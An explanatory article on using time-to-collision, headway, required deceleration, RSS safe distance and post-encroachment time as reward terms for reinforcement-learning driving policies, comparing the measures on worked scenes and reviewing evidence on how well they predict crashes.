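# Time-to-collision and other surrogate safety measures as reward terms for automated driving

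## What a surrogate safety measure is and how it enters a driving reward

A surrogate safety measure is a number that engineers compute from the motion of vehicles and use in place of crash data. The best known is time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their current speed and path. Road engineers have used such measures since the 1960s, mostly to identify dangerous junctions. Researchers who train automated vehicles by reinforcement learning now subtract from the vehicle's reward whenever the measure gets too small, so that the vehicle learns to keep its distance. Whether it also learns to drive safely depends on many design choices.

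### Learning to drive from a reward

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the vehicle observes to what it does: how hard to brake, say, given the gap ahead and its own speed. At each time step the learner receives a number, the reward. The sum of these numbers over a drive is the return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define it as a plain sum. For a drive that passes through T situations, one after the other, that gives

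$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{T-1}$$

Each r is the reward for one step, and it can depend on the situation the vehicle was in, the action the policy took and the situation that followed. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the average return. Most algorithms also discount later rewards a little. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a paper on learning from recorded driving, uses a factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step, so a reward three seconds away counts for about 74% of its value.

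Most of this training happens in a simulator because an untrained policy crashes often. CARLA, an open-source simulator of city and highway driving, is a common choice.

The obvious way to put safety into the reward is to give a penalty for a crash and zero otherwise. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite twelve works that do this. The method is simple and directly penalises what people want to avoid, but the agent learns slowly from it.

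Suppose a half-trained policy crashes once in 1,000 one-minute drives, and the simulator runs at ten steps a second. The learner then receives 600,000 safety rewards, and all but one of them are zero. The mistake behind the crash probably came some seconds before the impact, so the algorithm must also identify which of the last thirty or fifty actions caused it. As the policy improves, it crashes less often and has fewer crashes to learn from. Researchers call such a reward sparse, whereas a dense reward gives the learner useful information at most steps.

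Another problem, as Abouelazm and colleagues point out, is that a collision-only reward scores a drive full of near-collisions the same as a careful one. For example, one vehicle might brake early and stop 10 metres short of a stationary queue, while another brakes as late as it can and stops half a metre short. Both get a safety score of zero. If the reward also favours speed, as driving rewards usually do, the second drive scores higher, and the learner has a reason to brake even later until it collides.

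A larger penalty does not fix this, because a policy can always avoid crashing by not moving, and a learner that still drives badly may settle for that. *DriveMind* (2025), which tests rewards built with vision-language models, includes a baseline whose reward consists only of penalties, with nothing for progress. Learning with it was very slow or failed, since the best strategy was often to stay put. A second learning algorithm given the same kind of reward settled on policies with near-zero speed. Rewarding progress gets the vehicle moving again, but it also makes the half-metre stop attractive again.

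What the designer would like is a signal that arrives before the crash and gets worse as the crash gets closer.

### Where the measures come from

Road engineers faced the same shortage of crashes decades earlier. Even at a busy urban junction, a usable estimate of the danger can take several years of accident records, and those records are often unreliable. In the 1960s, researchers at General Motors tried counting events more frequent than crashes. *Traffic conflict characteristics* (Perkins and Harris, 1967) examined the accident potential of intersections, and the method that grew out of this work counts traffic conflicts, which are events that would end in a crash unless somebody brakes, changes lane or speeds up. Observers recorded rear-end, left-turn, cross-traffic and a few other types of conflict, and a location with many of them counted as hazardous before it had built up an accident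 history.

The case for using surrogate measures is partly statistical and partly ethical. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety research institute, described accidents as rare events that people can seldom observe systematically, and noted that unsafety itself is not visible at all. The U.S. Department of Transportation, in its report on a software tool for surrogate safety assessment, defines surrogate measures as measures of safety that do not rest on actual crashes. It sees a drawback in the older approach, because an agency that waits for an excess of crashes before repairing a road has to let those crashes happen.

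Critics have argued that the link between conflicts and crashes is weak or varies from site to site. For an engineer who counts conflicts to rank junctions, this is a problem of measurement error, because the drivers don't know about the count and have no reason to change how they drive. A reinforcement learner adjusts its driving thousands of times in response to the measure, so a measure that is good enough for ranking junctions can still be a poor one to optimise.

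### Time-to-collision and headway

Time-to-collision, or TTC, is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If an ego vehicle (the vehicle in training) drives at 20 metres per second, 24 metres behind a lead vehicle driving at 12 metres per second, the gap closes at 8 metres per second and TTC is 24 / 8 = 3 seconds. The calculation assumes that both vehicles keep their current motion, which they rarely do in a real emergency.

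Headway is the time by which a vehicle trails the one ahead, calculated as the gap divided by the following vehicle's own speed. In the same scene it is 24 / 20 = 1.2 seconds. If the lead vehicle speeds up to 20 metres per second, the headway stays at 1.2 seconds, but the gap no longer closes and TTC has no finite value. Code that computes TTC has to handle this case. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026), a paper on vehicles that cooperate at a junction, sets a small positive minimum for the closing speed, so that the division is always defined and a pair of vehicles that is not closing gets a very large TTC.

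To turn TTC into a reward, a designer picks a threshold, the value below which the penalty applies. Abouelazm and colleagues give the general form:

$$r_{safety} = \begin{cases} f(TTC) & \text{if } TTC < \text{threshold} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function f can be a constant fine, or it can grow as TTC shrinks. A concrete version comes from *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025), and *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) uses it again:

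$$f_{TTC} = \left(\frac{TTC}{\text{threshold}}\right)^2 - 1$$

With an illustrative threshold of 4 seconds, the scene above (TTC of 3 seconds) receives a penalty of 0.44 points at that time step. The penalty rises to 0.94 at 1 second and approaches 1 as TTC approaches zero. Above 4 seconds it is zero. The half-metre stop and the 10-metre stop will now usually get different scores, and the difference appears in the reward while the car is still braking.

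The signalised-intersection paper also includes a 50-point collision penalty and ends the drive when a crash occurs, because the policy can still crash despite the TTC penalty, particularly early in training. Before any weighting, the penalty for one crash equals the total penalty for fifty time steps at the worst possible TTC. Abouelazm and colleagues also recommend combining a sparse collision penalty with a dense term such as TTC or headway.

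Headway can also enter a reward as a measure of efficiency. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises low TTC in its safety term but puts headway in its efficiency term. It models headway with a skewed bell curve fitted to recordings of human drivers, which peaks at the headways people typically keep and has a long tail towards longer ones. A curve like this encourages the vehicle to keep typical human spacing, because the reward falls if it follows either too closely or too far back.

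### True reward or shaping term

The true reward is the part of the reward that measures outcomes people care about, such as arriving and not crashing. A shaping term is a part the designer adds to guide learning towards behaviour thought to be good. The learner receives the sum of the two. Knox and colleagues summarize the standard textbook advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", but they concede that the boundary between true reward and shaping is often unclear in driving, because the designer is not given a true objective to start from.

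A margin penalty is on that boundary, but it can easily be read as shaping. Keeping TTC above 4 seconds is not the purpose of a trip, and a low TTC along the way does no damage if the vehicle arrives unharmed. On this reading, the penalty helps a poor policy learn to avoid crashes and can be dropped once the policy is good. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats its own distance term this way. All its policies get 100 points for reaching the goal and lose 50 for a collision, but only the reward-shaping baseline also penalizes coming too close to another vehicle.

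But a near miss also has consequences of its own. It frightens the passenger, and the driver behind may have to brake hard. Knox and colleagues list passenger experience and the effects on people in other cars among the things a driving reward should measure. Abouelazm and colleagues go further and include a safe distance in their definition of safe driving. On that view, at least some of the penalty belongs in the true reward.

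A designer can test whether a penalty on small margins measures an outcome or only guides learning by imagining a policy with smaller margins and fewer crashes. If they would accept that policy without marking it down for its margins, the penalty is only shaping, a guide to learning. If they would still mark it down somewhat, that amount measures an outcome and the rest of the penalty is shaping. Most published TTC penalties look like a mixture of the two, labeled as a safety reward. *LA-RL* (2025), a highway-driving paper, adds its collision term and its TTC terms together and calls the sum safety.

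The distinction matters because optimisation affects each kind of term differently. Trading one true outcome against another can make the drive better overall, as when a policy uses a little more fuel to reduce crash risk a little and the weights are correct. But a policy that gains on a shaping term at the expense of real outcomes has got worse, even though its return has gone up. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

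Knox and colleagues mention a published penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a vehicle from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn that adding guidance terms to the usual safety rewards can leave a policy stuck behind other vehicles at low speed, but they still consider shaping effective in practice if designers look carefully for side effects.

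Side effects are hard to look for when nobody has written down which part of the reward is shaping and which is the true reward. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and were confident that 13 used shaping, including one that rewarded greater distance from other vehicles. They examined eight of those 13 closely, and none explicitly separated its shaping from its true reward. Some shaping methods guarantee that the shaping won't change which policies are best, but all of these methods require the designer to keep the two parts separate from the start.

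### How common these terms are

How often driving rewards use surrogate safety measures depends a lot on the subfield. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use CARLA. Going by the works it lists under each reward term, 72 penalise collisions and only two use TTC, one of which also uses headway. Two others reward a safe distance to the lead vehicle, and three reward distance from nearby obstacles. The review by Abouelazm and colleagues shows a similar imbalance. It cites twelve works for a bare collision penalty and three for TTC, one of which it also cites for headway.

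Li and colleagues give no counts, but they describe TTC and headway as usual terms in car-following rewards and list TTC among the safety terms for lane changes. The difference probably comes from the task. In car following, nearly everything that can go wrong is a collision with the vehicle ahead, and TTC measures how soon that would happen. A policy driving through a simulated town can also leave the road, run a red light or drift out of its lane, and much of the time it may have no lead vehicle.

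So only a minority of driving rewards include a TTC penalty, but it is standard in car following. It is still in use. The mixed-traffic, passenger-directed, roadside-unit and recorded-driving papers described above are all from 2026 and have a TTC term in their rewards.

### What the designer has to decide

Designing the reward starts with choosing a measure. TTC and headway give different indications of risk even when two vehicles travel at equal speed. A third option is the margin between the actual gap and the safe distance, which is the gap a vehicle needs to stop without impact if the one ahead brakes hard, given stated reaction time and braking limits.

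The measure then needs a threshold and a shape. The threshold determines when the reward starts penalizing the vehicle, and published values vary widely. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* uses a TTC of 2 seconds and reports that values in the literature range from 1.5 to 5 seconds.

Many designers combine the penalty with the other reward terms in a weighted sum. *Beyond Policy Support* instead multiplies the reward for progress by a TTC factor, which shrinks that reward when TTC is poor but never drops below 0.1, so moving forward always earns some reward. A collision anywhere in a 3.2-second stretch replaces the return for the whole stretch with −5.

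Penalties also differ in whose risk they count. The simple car-following version covers only the risk that the ego vehicle hits the one ahead. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) also includes the headway of the vehicle behind, so that the ego vehicle is penalized for cutting in front of another. *LA-RL* adds a TTC term for vehicles to the side.

The last step is testing. A policy trained to avoid low TTC will probably show good TTC figures, so those figures are weak evidence that the penalty worked. The tests have to measure crashes and progress separately and include what happens to other vehicles.

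## Which measure to penalise, and what each one misses

Most surrogate measures depend on an assumption about how the vehicles will move next. TTC is correct if both vehicles keep their speed, and a safe distance is the right gap if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes hard. When the assumption is wrong, the measure can indicate safety just before a crash, or danger when there is none. *Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on the highway*, which compares five indicators, warns that each covers only a predetermined set of pre-crash situations. A reward term based on one of these indicators does not penalise a policy for dangers outside that set.

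Two scenes show most of the differences between the measures. In Scene A, the ego vehicle follows 10 metres behind the lead vehicle, with both driving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). In Scene B, the ego vehicle drives at 10 metres per second towards a stationary queue 40 metres ahead. Scene A is reckless and Scene B is ordinary driving, so a good penalty would be large in A and zero in B.

### TTC and headway in the two scenes

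TTC wrongly ranks Scene A as safer than Scene B. In Scene A the gap is not closing, so TTC is infinite and the penalty is zero. In Scene B TTC is 40 / 10 = 4 seconds, which is low enough to trigger some of the published penalties.

Suppose the lead vehicle in Scene A brakes at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². During that second the gap shrinks from 10 to 6 metres and the closing speed grows to 8 m/s. The vehicles collide about 0.65 seconds later. The ego vehicle would still crash if it braked at 8 m/s² after the same delay. TTC falls below 4 seconds about 0.3 seconds after the lead vehicle starts braking, but by then the ego vehicle would crash even if it immediately braked at 4 m/s².

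A policy that settles 10 metres behind another car at motorway speed has made its mistake long before a TTC penalty applies. If the lead vehicles in the simulator seldom brake hard, the penalty may never apply, and the policy can learn to follow closely.

Situations without a usable TTC are common. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a study of real expressway data, finds that proximity measures cannot represent roughly half of all following states. This is expected, since a follower holding a steady gap is slower than the vehicle ahead about half the time. The paper proposes a measure that also uses the follower's closing acceleration, and its simulations link that acceleration to collisions when the leader brakes. So far, the evidence for the new measure comes from the paper that introduced it.

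Adding acceleration to TTC helps a little. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) reviews several dozen measures, including potential TTC, which assumes that the follower keeps its speed and the lead vehicle keeps its current deceleration. When the lead vehicle in Scene A starts to brake at 8 m/s², potential TTC is 1.6 seconds, while ordinary TTC is still infinite. A second earlier, before either vehicle brakes, neither measure gives any warning.

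Headway sorts the two scenes correctly, at 0.33 seconds in A and 4 seconds in B. If two vehicles at the same speed brake equally hard, the follower loses only the distance it covers before it reacts. Headway is then the longest reaction time that avoids a crash, and 0.33 seconds is very short. According to *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), Swedish police use 1 second as the limit for fines, while Germany fines drivers below 0.9 seconds and recommends 1.8.

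Headway does not depend on the speed of the vehicle ahead. An ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind another vehicle, has a headway of 2 seconds whether the other vehicle is also travelling at 30 m/s or is stationary. The first case is reasonable, but in the second the ego vehicle has to brake immediately at 7.5 m/s² to avoid a collision. TTC distinguishes the two cases, since it is infinite in the first and 2 seconds in the second.

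TTC and headway measure different things. Vogel compared them in 2003 and concluded that they are independent of each other. In recorded traffic, vehicles with a dangerously low TTC nearly always have a short headway too, but many vehicles with a short headway have a comfortable TTC.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret those short headways. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer TTC because a low TTC marks a situation that needs an immediate response, whereas a short headway may be harmless. This is a good argument for using TTC to count dangerous moments, but a weaker one for using it in a reward, because the policy chooses its headway long before the emergency, and that choice largely determines whether the next hard braking ends in a crash. A car-following reward that uses TTC therefore needs something else to cover Scene A.

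### Required deceleration

A driver approaching a queue mostly cares about how hard they will have to brake. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash, or DRAC, measures this directly:

$$DRAC = \frac{(v_{ego} - v_{lead})^2}{2d}$$

Here d is the gap and the two v's are the vehicles' speeds. The formula applies only when the ego vehicle is faster than the lead vehicle. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) notes the assumption that the lead vehicle continues its current motion.

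In Scene B, DRAC is 100 / 80 = 1.25 m/s², which is gentle braking, so a penalty on high DRAC would rightly not apply. TTC is less informative because it leaves out how much speed the vehicle has to lose. At 30 m/s and 120 metres from the queue, TTC is again 4 seconds, but the vehicle now has to brake at 3.75 m/s². DRAC equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so at the same TTC, tripling the closing speed triples the required braking.

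In Scene A, however, DRAC is zero until the lead vehicle brakes. When the ego vehicle reacts one second later, it would need to brake at about 13 m/s² to avoid the crash, far harder than the lead vehicle's 8 m/s² emergency stop.

A designer can make DRAC easier to interpret by dividing it by the deceleration available to the ego vehicle. Westhofen and colleagues list this ratio as the brake threat number. At 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent the collision. With 4 m/s² available, Scene B has a brake threat number of 0.31. On ice, where only 1 m/s² may be available, the number rises to 1.25, which correctly indicates that the vehicle will hit the queue. The review also describes a car-following version that assumes the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can and allows for the follower's reaction time. This version fixes the problem in Scene A and is similar to the safe-distance approach.

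### The safe distance

The best-known safe distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of formal driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the worst case for two cars in one lane. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind speeds up until it reacts and only then brakes. The safe distance is the smallest gap that still avoids contact:

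$$d_{safe} = \left[ v_{ego}\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_{ego} + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{ego}} - \frac{v_{lead}^2}{2\,b_{lead}} \right]_+$$

The symbols are:

- v_ego and v_lead, the speeds of the vehicle behind and the vehicle ahead.
- ρ (rho), the response time, from the moment the lead vehicle brakes to the moment the ego vehicle does.
- a, the highest acceleration of the ego vehicle during the response time.
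- b_ego, the least braking the ego vehicle will apply once it responds. The RSS paper writes it as a_min,brake.
- b_lead, the hardest braking the lead vehicle may apply, written a_max,brake in the paper.
- [ ]₊, which replaces a negative result with zero.

The first two terms give the distance the ego vehicle covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last is the braking distance of the lead vehicle, which reduces the required gap because the lead vehicle also moves forward while it stops.

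With a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the lead vehicle, the sum for Scene A is 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25, or about 103 metres. The actual gap is 10 metres, which is 93 metres too short. For Scene B the sum is 10 + 1 + 18 − 0 = 29 metres. The actual gap is 40 metres, which is 11 metres more than required. The measure classifies both scenes correctly and, unlike headway, accounts for the speed of the vehicle ahead.

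The result in Scene A is so large because the two braking rates differ. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, describes the follower's rate as comfortable braking and the leader's as emergency braking. The follower therefore keeps enough room to stop comfortably behind a car making an emergency stop.

A safe distance also comes with its own threshold. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts this as an advantage of distance-based measures, since a time-based measure requires someone to decide how many seconds are too few. With RSS, though, the designer still sets the threshold by choosing the response time, the acceleration and the two braking rates.

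Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following their RSS rules never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than b_lead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules for traffic in the same direction and in opposite directions. The proof holds only if the rear car brakes whenever the gap becomes unsafe. A reward penalty based on the RSS distance does not provide the same guarantee, because a policy may gain more reward from progress than it loses by not braking.

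As of 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no state-of-the-art reinforcement learning approach for driving that used RSS. In their review, they recommend investigating whether it could help define safety more clearly in rewards.

### What the safe distance costs

A gap of 103 metres at 30 metres per second is a headway of 3.4 seconds, nearly twice the 1.8 seconds recommended in Germany. If every vehicle is 5 metres long and keeps that gap, a lane carries about 1,000 vehicles an hour, compared with about 1,830 at the recommended headway.

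Both figures depend heavily on the parameters. The table changes one parameter at a time and keeps both vehicles at 30 metres per second.

| Change to the parameters | Safe distance | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 103 m | 1,000 |
| Response time 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 79 m | 1,280 |
| Ego braking 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 60 m | 1,660 |
| Ego braking 8 m/s² instead of 4 | 39 m | 2,470 |
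| No limit on lead braking | 159 m | 660 |

The last row shows the case where the lead vehicle can stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this extreme case to explain that assuming harder braking by the lead vehicle is safer, but makes driving too defensive for traffic to flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for automated vehicles and human drivers and for wet or icy roads. Without such a standard, every research group has to choose its own values, so penalising "RSS violations" may produce quite different behaviour in two papers.

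The 10-metre gap in Scene A is too short in every row of the table, and Scene B stays safe unless the ego vehicle's assumed braking drops below about 2.5 m/s². But the shortfall in Scene A shrinks from 93 metres to 29 metres when the assumed braking rises from 4 m/s² to 8 m/s². A penalty proportional to the shortfall would therefore differ by a factor of about three for the same driving.

Whether the lost capacity matters depends on how many vehicles drive this way. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, simulated motorway traffic with a growing share of cars on adaptive cruise control. With a suitable driving strategy, each additional percentage point of these cars raised capacity by about 0.3%. This shows that the way a minority of cars follow others can affect the whole road. Cars that kept a 3.4-second gap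 would presumably lower capacity. In dense traffic, other drivers would also move into a 103-metre gap, and the ego vehicle would then have to fall back to reopen it.

### Post-encroachment time

The measures so far suit vehicles that travel one behind the other. Post-encroachment time, or PET, is for paths that cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the area where the paths overlap and the other entering it:

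$$PET = t_{entry}(\text{second road user}) - t_{exit}(\text{first road user})$$

Suppose a cyclist crosses in front of the ego vehicle and clears the shared area 0.4 seconds before the vehicle gets there, so PET is 0.4 seconds. If both keep a steady speed, they are never on course to collide, and TTC is infinite throughout. Yet if the cyclist had wobbled for half a second, they would have crashed.

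PET requires no assumption about speed or direction because it is calculated from what happened, but this is also its main limitation. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that observed PET has no value until the second road user enters the area, so it cannot warn of that event. A reinforcement learner can still use it, but only as a sparse signal, like a collision penalty.

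PET also leaves out many encounters. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) had people walk across the path of an automated vehicle on a fixed track. The researchers calculated PET only when the person crossed in front of the vehicle, and could not calculate TTC when the two were not on a collision course. PET also does not measure potential harm, so a PET of 0.4 seconds counts the same whether the vehicle passes at walking pace or at 50 km/h.

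A designer can get a value before the encounter ends by predicting both paths and comparing the arrival times. Westhofen and colleagues call this predictive encroachment time. It gives odd values in car following with constant speeds. In Scene A it is 0.33 seconds, the same as headway. In Scene B it is zero, because a straight-line prediction puts the ego vehicle and the queue in the same place at the same time, and it would still be zero if the queue were 400 metres away. A designer who uses this measure needs to limit how far ahead the prediction runs or apply the measure only to crossing traffic.

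The table below puts the measures side by side.

| Measure | Assumed motion | Conflicts it can register | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Both keep their speed and path | Closing on a vehicle ahead, and crossing paths if computed in two dimensions | Infinite | 4 s |
| Headway | Ego keeps its speed; lead speed plays no part | Following too closely | 0.33 s | 4 s |
| DRAC | Lead keeps its speed, ego brakes evenly | Closing on a vehicle ahead | 0 | 1.25 m/s² |
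| RSS safe distance | Lead brakes hard, ego reacts late | Following too closely and closing; a separate formula covers oncoming traffic | 93 m too short | 11 m to spare |
| Observed PET | None | Crossing paths, after the event | 0.33 s, measured at a point on the lane | No value while the queue stands |

For car following alone, the safe distance is the best of these measures on the two scenes, provided the designer picks parameters that are workable in real traffic. DRAC and headway together are a reasonable substitute, because DRAC covers closing speed and headway covers tailgating. Neither the safe distance nor this pair is much use at a junction.

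### Oncoming and crossing traffic

Car-following formulas use speed along a single line, so code that applies them to traffic from other directions can return badly wrong values without raising an error.

Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, turned the usual set-up around. They trained an agent to make Apollo, Baidu's driving software, crash in a simulator. In one experiment the agent controlled only the speed of another car. It received 100 points for a collision and otherwise 1 / TTC at each step, so it gained by making TTC small. The other car starts on the far side of a crossroads and drives towards Apollo. The paper calculates TTC as

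$$TTC = \frac{\text{distance}}{|\text{speed of other car} - \text{speed of Apollo}|}$$

Two cars 60 metres apart, each driving towards the other at 10 metres per second, will meet in 3 seconds. The TTC formula gives this answer if the oncoming car's speed is negative, because the denominator is then 20 metres per second. If both speeds are positive, the denominator is zero, TTC is infinite and the agent receives no penalty for a head-on approach.

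The paper does not state a sign convention. Its explanation that TTC falls as the two cars drive faster towards each other fits signed speeds. But it uses negative velocity to mean that the other car is reversing, which suggests that driving forwards counts as positive whichever way the car faces. In that case, two cars approaching each other at equal speed do get an infinite TTC. Only the code could show which convention the experiment used.

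In the crash that the agent found, the other car moved out of Apollo's path, waited for Apollo to come up behind it and then reversed into Apollo. If the speeds had no direction, the formula gave the agent a higher reward for reversing than for driving at Apollo head-on. The crash is real either way, but the agent may have found it partly because of an error in the reward.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), which also trains an agent to cause failures, avoids the ambiguity by stating that an oncoming vehicle has negative velocity. Its safe distances follow RSS, which has a separate formula for vehicles driving towards each other. That formula adds the two stopping distances, including the response times. If both cars brake at 4 m/s² and the other parameters are as before, two cars driving towards each other at 10 m/s each need 29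 + 29 = 58 metres between them. The same-direction formula would wrongly give 23 metres, even with the minus sign, because it squares the lead vehicle's speed.

Crossing traffic causes a similar problem. Two cars drive at 10 metres per second towards the same crossing point from roads at right angles, and each is 30 metres away. They will collide in 3 seconds, but the difference between their speeds is zero. One fix is to divide the straight-line distance between the cars by the rate at which it shrinks, which gives the correct time of 42.4 / 14.1 = 3 seconds.

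If the other car is 40 metres from the crossing point instead of 30, the repaired formula gives 3.6 seconds, even though the ego vehicle gets there a second before the other car and they don't collide. The formula also gives 3 seconds for the two oncoming cars above when each is in its own lane and they will pass safely. Using this version in the reward therefore gives a policy an incentive to slow down for every oncoming car.

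A correct TTC calculation predicts where both vehicles will be at each future moment and finds the first moment they touch. Westhofen and colleagues define TTC this way, with a value of infinity if the vehicles never touch. They warn that the calculation must account for the vehicles' shapes. If it treats each vehicle as a point, it detects a collision only when both points reach exactly the same place at the same time, which almost never happens at a junction. TTC is then infinite in many dangerous scenes.

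Even with proper shapes, a near miss has an infinite TTC. One remedy from the same review is to calculate the time and distance of closest approach. For the cars 30 and 40 metres from the crossing, these are 3.5 seconds and about 7 metres between their centres. Another is to count the required acceleration only when the cars would reach the crossing soon and at nearly the same time. The condition is that the squares of their predicted arrival times differ by less than 3. Here the squares are 9 and 16, a difference of 7, so this measure is zero. A designer can tighten or relax such a condition to choose which near misses to penalise.

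Researchers have worked on two-dimensional TTC for at least a decade. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) traces several versions, and *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) covers sideswipes and rear-end collisions for vehicles that bend in the middle. But papers don't all use "TTC" for the same quantity. *Addressing unobserved heterogeneity at road user level* (2022), a study of conflicts at a toll plaza, estimates it from the difference between the vehicles' arrival times at the area where their paths overlap. For the cars 30 and 40 metres away, that difference is 1 second, whereas TTC under the strict definition is infinite. Anyone who copies a threshold from another paper should check which quantity it applies to.

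### How well the measures predict crashes

These differences matter partly because the evidence does not clearly show that any one measure predicts crashes better than the others. Most of that evidence comes from road engineering, where researchers count conflicts at many sites and compare the counts with accident records.

In one of the larger validation studies, the US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008), a team modelled 83 intersections in British Columbia in a traffic simulator, ran morning peak traffic through them, counted the conflicts and compared the counts with crash records in several statistical tests. *PRISA* (2026), a paper on assessing intersections with roadside laser scanners, reports that validation work in this field has shown a significant correlation between simulated conflicts and real crashes at signalised intersections,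 although a statistically significant correlation can be weak.

A separate sensitivity analysis in the 2008 report used four simulators to model five other intersections. These are the morning peak-hour conflict counts for three of those intersections.

| Simulator | Intersection 1 | Intersection 2 | Intersection 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISSIM | 85 | 181 | 59 |
| AIMSUN | 271 | 997 | 128 |
| Paramics | 427 | 565 | 46 |
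| TEXAS | 2,178 | 2,242 | 138 |

At the first intersection, the highest conflict count from the four simulators is about 26 times the lowest. The road layout is the same in each, so the count evidently depends heavily on how the simulated drivers behave. All four simulators still rank the three intersections in the same order. Three sites is a small sample, and a busy junction will tend to have more conflicts in any simulator, but the result fits what other researchers say about these measures.

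*Simulating the Unseen* (2025), which argues for new methods of crash prediction, concludes that surrogate measures are reliable for ranking relative severity but not for estimating absolute risk. Their correlation with crashes varies with context, threshold and study design. A TTC between 1 and 2.5 seconds is particularly hard to interpret, because many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. Some researchers estimate crash rates from the most severe near misses using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for rare events. According to the paper, this depends on strong, hard-to-verify assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

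If one policy has a lower TTC penalty than another in the same simulator and traffic, that is some evidence that it is safer. The penalty is not a sound basis for estimating the number of crashes or for comparing totals from different simulators.

Measurement error is a further problem when the reward comes from recorded traffic, because cameras and laser scanners do not give exact positions as a simulator does. *HERMES* (2026), which predicts conflicts at signalised intersections, cites a study from the same year in which automatically derived PET was generally more robust than TTC, though both were less reliable than values from ground-truth trajectories. TTC divides by the difference between two vehicles' speeds, so when the speeds are nearly equal, a small error in either one can cause a large error in TTC.

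Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the link between "almost an accident" and "an accident" probably fails in difficult, rare cases. They are discussing disengagements, the moments when a human safety driver takes over from an automated vehicle, which developers count because near-accidents are more frequent than accidents. Training on a surrogate makes the problem worse, because a policy that has learned to avoid ordinary near misses will have most of its remaining crashes in the difficult, rare cases, where the surrogate was least reliable.

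## Setting the threshold and the shape of the penalty

The threshold and shape of a TTC penalty determine how much a close call lowers the reward and how easily other terms can offset that loss. Several recent papers start from a car-following reward that Zhu and colleagues published in 2019. Readers can check it by hand, and its weaknesses recur in newer rewards.

### A reward built from recorded traffic

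Zhu and colleagues used 1,341 recordings of one vehicle following another on a motorway near San Francisco, all from 45 minutes of one afternoon in 2005. In their simulator the lead vehicle repeats its recorded motion (log replay), and every 0.1 seconds the policy picks an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s². The reward for each step has three terms, all with a weight of 1:

$$r = F_{TTC} + F_{headway} - F_{jerk}$$

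The safety term is a natural logarithm with a threshold of 7 seconds:

$$F_{TTC} = \begin{cases} \log(TTC/7) & \text{if } 0 \le TTC \le 7 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The penalty is zero at a TTC of 7 seconds, −0.34 at 5 seconds and −1.95 at 1 second, and it has no lower limit as TTC approaches zero.

The headway term uses the skewed bell curve described earlier, a lognormal distribution fitted to the recorded headways. It peaks at about 0.65 points for a headway of about 1.3 seconds and falls towards zero at shorter and longer headways.

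Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as jolting. The penalty is the squared jerk divided by 3,600, which is the square of the largest jerk the policy can produce. Equal weights don't give the terms equal influence, because a jerk of 5 m/s³, about the most the trained policy produced, is penalized by only 0.007 points.

In the test, the minimum TTC fell below 5 seconds in about 8% of the simulated events, compared with nearly 35% for the human drivers in the recordings. The policy also kept its headway between 1 and 2 seconds, while human headways ranged from 0 to 6 seconds.

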